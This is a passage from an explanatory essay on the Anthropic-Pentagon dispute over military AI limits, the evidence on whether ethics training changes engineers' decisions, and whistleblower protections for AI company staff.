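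Competition makes it hard for one company to keep such limits alone. The war in Ukraine also changed some people's minds about whether working with armed forces was wrong. By 2025 the leading American developers were mostly discussing which military uses to allow, and Anthropic was among the most eager suppliers. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

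### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic's broad terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

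*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) explains Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei, the company's chief executive, did not object to autonomous weapons in principle and called the partially autonomous ones in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy". He argued that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person. He also argued that surveillance law was out of date. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

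Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it. In March the department formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws.

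The department said it did not intend to carry out mass surveillance or remove people from targeting decisions. Fortune (2026) suggested that the dispute might be over what each side meant by "autonomous" and "surveillance". If so, the limits would have blocked little that the department planned to do, but they still determined who would settle a borderline case.

The department had other suppliers. Common Dreams reported that Elon Musk's xAI had already signed an agreement and that Google was close to one. OpenAI reached its own deal within a day or so of Anthropic's refusal. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) claims the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a ban on high-stakes automated decisions, but the deal's terms work differently.

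| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Where the model runs | On systems that Anthropic can't see into | On cloud servers, with OpenAI's filters |
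| How the company can enforce the limits | By contract only | By contract, filters and security-cleared staff |

OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker on paper, because it prohibits only what existing rules already prohibit. OpenAI answers that its contract refers to those rules as they stand today, so the government cannot loosen the limit by changing them later. It also argues that a model in the cloud cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, which would need the model on board. Keeping the model in the cloud is a practical obstacle, but a weapon with a good data link could still receive instructions from a server. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim to have prevented mass domestic surveillance "misleading at best". On 2 March OpenAI announced additional wording covering personal data bought from companies.

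Even so, OpenAI's limits may be easier to enforce. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude or change a model after delivering it, so it would have had to learn of a violation from someone else.

### What the courts decided

Two courts have reached different conclusions about the two designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set one aside in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The department had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company could not. Under Secretary Emil Michael had also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei had told the department before the sanctions that Anthropic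 did not object to that use.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law did not require a bad motive. Even without remote access, Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and the department needs new versions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and sabotage and did not cover a supplier that was open about its restrictions. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

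The appeals decision lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Lin blocked the wider measures, including the government-wide ban and the order that contractors do no business with Anthropic (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

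The government's technical argument is hard to reconcile with its deal with OpenAI. OpenAI runs its model in the cloud and controls the filters, which gives it more power to interrupt military work than Anthropic had. The deal fits better with the appeals court's main explanation, which is that the department considered "all lawful uses" an essential term and Anthropic would not accept it.

### Does refusing make anyone safer?

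Defenders of the department's position start from democratic control, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. They add that soldiers need to know their tools will work. According to Michael, Anthropic suggested in December 2025 that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. A commander under attack could not wait for that. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a conservative think tank, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses.

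Anthropic's supporters can accept most of this. Amodei agreed that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. A contractor can sell a product for only some purposes without taking control of military decisions. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief on Anthropic's side, as did employees of OpenAI and Google, so the disagreement does not simply divide soldiers from technologists.

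Whether a company reduces harm by refusing to supply its model depends on what the army does instead. Suppose that in 1,000 attacks a careful company's model would choose the wrong target 20 times, a rival's model 30 times, and a system with a person in control 10 times. Refusal would then prevent 10 mistakes if the army kept a person in control, but add 10 if it bought the rival's model. With these invented figures, refusal reduces the expected number of mistakes only if the army is more likely to keep a person in control than to buy the rival's model.

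In February 2026 the department could turn to other suppliers immediately, which supports the view that when one developer refuses, the work mostly goes to another. Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. But OpenAI's deal also contained limits on surveillance and weapons, and OpenAI asked the government to offer the same terms to every company. Anthropic's refusal may have made those limits easier to obtain, or OpenAI may have wanted them anyway. The penalties could also discourage smaller suppliers from seeking limits, since they have less money for lawyers.

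Refusal can also hurt a country that is defending itself. DJI suspended sales to both the invader and the country it invaded. This was consistent with its opposition to any combat use, but if one army depended more on imported drones, the suspension hurt that army more. A company that instead supplies only the defender has to judge which side that is, and will often follow its own government's view. Chinese and American companies could then arm opposite sides, each believing it was acting responsibly.

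A limit is easier to defend when it rests on something that can be tested. Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because of their reliability, and it offered to work with the department to make them more reliable. The two sides could have agreed on a test and an acceptable error rate, and lifted the limit if a model passed. A test could not settle how much a government should be allowed to surveil its own citizens, but Congress could, by deciding whether agencies need a warrant to buy people's data. Companies would then have less reason to write limits on surveillance into their contracts.

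## Does training students and staff change their decisions?

Training can improve people's ethical reasoning and their confidence in it, but researchers have rarely checked whether it changes what trainees do at work. Limited evidence suggests that a class can influence choices people make freely, such as what to have for lunch. An engineer who wants to hold back code or delay a product has more to lose and often lacks the authority to do so.

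### An exercise for engineers

UNODA's 2025 handbook has a 21-page how-to chapter, *Responsible innovation for peace and security*. Teachers can also use UNODA's slides for three sessions, *Responsible AI for Peace and Security* (2025). In the first session, groups of four or five students look for ways AI could undermine peace and security. The second covers who governs AI. In the third, students assess a technology by mapping what could go wrong, judging whether the risk is tolerable, and deciding what to do about it.

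Suppose a doctoral student has written software that lets a group of drones search a forest for a missing hiker, and wants to put the code online. One mapping method in the slides is a fault tree, which starts with a harm and works backwards through everything that has to happen first. If the harm is an armed group attacking a convoy with coordinated drones, the group would need drones, explosives, the software, and someone able to adapt it. The student's decision directly affects only the group's access to the software.

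The student then scores each misuse by multiplying its likelihood by its impact. The slides share this method with Righetti and Boulanin's scoring scheme for robotics. The table applies it to the drone software, with invented ratings from 1 to 5.

| Possible misuse | Likelihood | Impact | Risk | Risk if the student publishes only the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An armed group coordinates explosive drones | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
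| An army improves its own drone swarms | 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| A prankster disrupts an airport | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The student can accept a risk, reduce it, avoid it by stopping the work, or transfer it to someone better placed to deal with it. The slides describe acceptance as unlikely for risks to peace and security. Taken literally, that is too strict, because almost any general-purpose tool carries some risk of this kind.

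Finally, the student chooses a measure. A technical fix might limit how many drones the software can control. A "diffusion fix" changes who receives the work, for instance by publishing the paper without the code. In the example, withholding the code halves the risk from the armed group but does not reduce the risk from the army, whose engineers can rebuild the software from the paper. The student could also raise the problem with colleagues, the university or the government.

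The scores are useful for starting a discussion about risks, but they can't settle disagreements. A pandemic may be a million times worse than a prank, yet its impact score on this scale is at most five times as high. UNODA gives a second formula, hazard × exposure × vulnerability, which encourages students to think about the people at risk and how well they can protect themselves.

### What the workshops found

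SIPRI and UNODA ran five workshops for graduate students and four roundtables with professors. Eighteen students from 13 countries attended the two-day workshop in Tallinn in February 2024, and 18 from 11 countries attended the one in Lisbon that June, according to UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025). They worked in teams to practise attacking and defending imaginary projects, and did their own risk assessments. For the Brussels workshop that November, the organisers chose students partly for their motivation and required no prior knowledge of ethics or security. They assigned no work outside the workshop, and everyone who completed the workshop received a United Nations certificate.

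Boulanin and colleagues found that the students' understanding of security risks was superficial and uneven, and that they often lacked the words to connect their work with international security. Many doctoral students said it took a lot of imagination to see how theoretical research could cause harm. Professors of robotics and AI said academics had too few means and incentives to think about misuse systematically.

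Neither Boulanin and colleagues nor UNODA reported measuring what participants did afterwards, so we don't know whether any of them later changed a project, withheld code or consulted a review board. Even if some had, it would have been hard to tell whether the workshop was the reason, because people who apply for a workshop on responsible AI probably care about the subject already.

If the organisers had more suitable applicants than places, they could have tested the effect cheaply by drawing lots. Two years later, outsiders could have examined both groups' papers and code without knowing who had attended. Five workshops of 18 would give 90 people in each group. In the audit of automated hacking papers, 15 per cent of papers reported a concrete step against misuse. If the same share of students who had not attended reported one, the trial would have about a four in five chance of detecting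 a rise to 33 per cent among those who had, but could easily miss a smaller rise.

Most students get much less training than a two-day workshop. Righetti and Boulanin point out in *Navigating the Dual-Use Dilemma* that most universities do not teach dual-use risk, although graduates may have to decide whether their work needs an export licence. New York University, Delft, Umeå and Tallinn have tried to bring ethics and responsible innovation into technical education, but Boulanin and colleagues regard them as exceptions. In some countries the government sets the curriculum, so a willing professor can't simply add a class.

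### Small companies want a checklist

Small and medium-sized companies make up the largest share of Europe's AI industry. They lack the resources for a full risk assessment, so at an online roundtable their representatives asked Boulanin and colleagues for checklists, self-assessments and simple ways to screen customers that don't require a compliance department. The researchers call their evidence on students' and small companies' understanding anecdotal, but a company with ten employees plausibly has no biosecurity specialist.

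A checklist can remind an engineer to ask who is buying a product or whether someone could remove its safety limits. It is less useful for a misuse that nobody thought to list, and busy staff may tick every box without thinking. It would probably work best if certain answers required the company to get outside advice. Several small companies could share the cost of that advice.

Some companies already have staff who know how to investigate a buyer and recognise a suspicious order. These staff run internal compliance programmes, the procedures companies use to follow export-control law. Kolja Brockmann, writing in the same UNODA series as Righetti and Boulanin, recommends learning from these programmes. The staff's experience is most relevant to misuse by customers and much less relevant to what strangers do with published code.

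### What stronger studies measured

Evaluations of ethics teaching in computer science mostly measure students' self-reported attitudes. *The effectiveness of embedded values analysis modules in Computer Science education* (Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, 2023) studied short ethics modules that Northeastern University had added to its computing courses. The results suggested that the modules improved students' moral attitudes, and students felt better prepared for ethical problems in their careers. The study did not follow the students after they started work.

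There is more research on ethics training for scientists. *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?* (Watts, Medeiros and colleagues, 2017) combined 66 studies with about 10,000 participants. On average, training improved results by roughly half a standard deviation, which would place the average trained person above about 69 per cent of untrained people. This is a respectable effect for a course, but the studies mostly tested knowledge, attitudes and ethical reasoning rather than recording conduct.

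The type of teaching seems to matter. In *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training* (2022), Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues analysed 30 studies and found that courses worked best when they involved people emotionally in working out how to handle a problem, and that purely intellectual discussion was less effective. This is encouraging for UNODA's team exercises, though none of the 30 studies tested them.

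*A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (Antes, Murphy and colleagues, 2009) found that separate ethics seminars did better than lessons embedded in existing courses, which complicates the common advice to build ethics into technical courses. Embedded lessons may still be the better choice for a whole university, because they reach students who would never sign up for a seminar.

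Anderson, Horn and colleagues (2007) surveyed more than 3,000 scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health about their own conduct for *What Do Mentoring and Training in the Responsible Conduct of Research Have to Do with Scientists' Misbehavior?*. Early-career researchers with ethics training were more likely than those without it to admit to problems in handling data. Among mid-career researchers, those who had received training both in separate courses and as part of other teaching were less likely to admit to several kinds of misconduct, including cutting corners.

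The training probably didn't make young scientists behave worse. It may have taught them to recognise their own mistakes, or universities may have trained the groups where problems were most common. Early-career scientists reported fewer problems if their mentors had discussed ethics with them, and more if their mentors had advised them on how to survive in their profession. A supervisor's example may therefore matter more than a course, although a survey can't establish the cause.

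The clearest evidence that a class can change conduct comes from philosophy. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, assigned 1,332 students to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity, then examined campus restaurant receipts for 495 of them. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52 per cent in the other group.

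The discussion changed students' opinions more than their behaviour. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the students who had discussed meat thought it unethical to eat meat from factory farms, compared with 29 per cent of the others. That gap of 14 percentage points is twice the fall in meat purchases. Changing one's lunch is also easy, since a student needs no permission to order something else and doesn't lose a job by doing so.

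Biologists have worried about dual use for longer than computer scientists, but research on dual-use teaching has mostly examined how common it is. *Fostering the Biosecurity Norm* (2008), by Giulio Mancini and James Revill, examined life science courses at 57 European universities. Only three universities had a module specifically on biosecurity, and it was always optional. In a survey of American life scientists, reported by the US National Research Council in 2009, about 15 per cent of respondents said that concern about dual use had led them to change their work, for example by avoiding a project or a collaboration. Most of the scientists contacted did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually concerned. The survey also did not test whether training had caused the changes.

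### Why people who see a risk may not act

Engineering education can make students less concerned about society. Leonard Günzel, an underwater robotics engineer, cites research by the sociologist Erin Cech, who found that American engineering students' concern for public welfare declined during their studies. Günzel finished his master's degree without being required to take an ethics course. Engineers in his field paint research robots yellow and military ones grey, and he began to question his education after hearing a colleague say that a project partner could paint their robot grey and sell it to the military.

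Because of that finding, researchers evaluating a course need to compare its students with a similar group that did not take it. If concern would otherwise have fallen, a course that keeps it steady has done some good, but comparing students before and after the course would show no effect.

Günzel's fellow students often said, "if I don't do it, someone else will do it". This is sometimes an excuse, but sometimes someone else really would do the work. A good course could teach students to tell the difference, for instance by asking how many other people have the necessary skills.

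Academic careers also reward speed. A month spent assessing misuse delays a doctoral student's next paper, and Boulanin and colleagues note that promotion systems give no credit for the assessment. Large universities often have a board that can advise on misuse and export controls, but researchers usually have to approach it themselves. Junior researchers reportedly often don't, sometimes even when they have a duty to. Conference reviewers ask about ethics, but usually after the work is finished.

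Teaching staff face similar pressure. Günzel describes curricula so full of technical material that ethics looks dispensable, and cites research by Taebi and Kastenberg that engineering departments sometimes treat work on ethics as "second-rate". Students notice what their supervisors value. Some British research funders have asked doctoral training centres to offer assessed coursework, with responsible innovation as one possible subject. Grading gives students a reason to take the subject seriously, but a good grade doesn't show that they will apply what they learned when they face a deadline.

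An engineer in a company may recognise a danger but have no power to stop the project. In the formula R = f × a × s × (1 − d), training mainly raises f, the share of harmful uses that staff foresee. Suppose it raises f from 0.6 to 0.9, while s stays at 0.8 and d at 0.5. If managers act on half the warnings (a = 0.5), the share of expected harm avoided (R) rises from 12 to 18 per cent. If they act on one warning in ten (a = 0.1), it rises from 2.4 to 3.6 per cent, a fifth of the gain.

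Companies can therefore get more out of training by giving staff the right to delay a project. For example, an engineer could pause a release for a week while someone outside the product team examines their concern. Managers would complain about false alarms, but a fixed time limit would limit the delay each one causes.

### When an employee objects

Employees who can't persuade their managers may protest, as Google's staff did over Project Maven, or resign, as several safety researchers at OpenAI did in 2024. Günzel thinks the resignations helped start a public debate and bring about a new safety board at OpenAI. But people who resign lose access to the models and influence over later decisions.

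In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides. OpenAI accused the researchers of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe the violations in detail.

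Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor. The researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

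These accounts are partly compatible. A researcher could break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company could enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. Outsiders would need to know what the rule said, what the researchers shared, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. An independent reviewer could examine this without publishing secrets.

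The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. The three feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If employees cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed, their safest choice is to say little, so the evaluator and everyone who relies on its report learn less.

### What whistleblower law covers

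Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegal activity, but many dangerous decisions about AI are legal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in their 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

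California's 2025 law on frontier AI closed part of this gap. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no other rule. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove it would have dismissed them anyway.

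The limits of this protection matter for international security. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and arise in one of a few ways, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction. An employee who discovers that a foreign government is using the company's model to manipulate an election would probably not qualify on that ground. Most engineers outside the safety teams would probably not qualify either, although they may be the first to notice a problem.

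The law also specifies who may receive a report, including California's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and certain colleagues with the power to investigate. Private evaluators such as METR are not on the list, so an employee who gives METR information without the company's permission cannot count on this protection, however serious the danger. California's older whistleblower law covers more workers but mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

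The European Union's rules are broader in some ways. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. They can report a concern internally or directly to the authorities. They can usually disclose it publicly only if the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. An employee still has to connect the concern to a possible breach of the Act, which is easier when the company didn't run a safety test than when it ran one badly.

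Companies could fill some of the remaining gaps through their contracts. A developer that invites an outside evaluator to investigate an accident could name the staff who may speak to it, list the details they must leave out, and promise not to punish anyone who follows those rules. It could also let the evaluator report to the board if employees seem afraid to talk.
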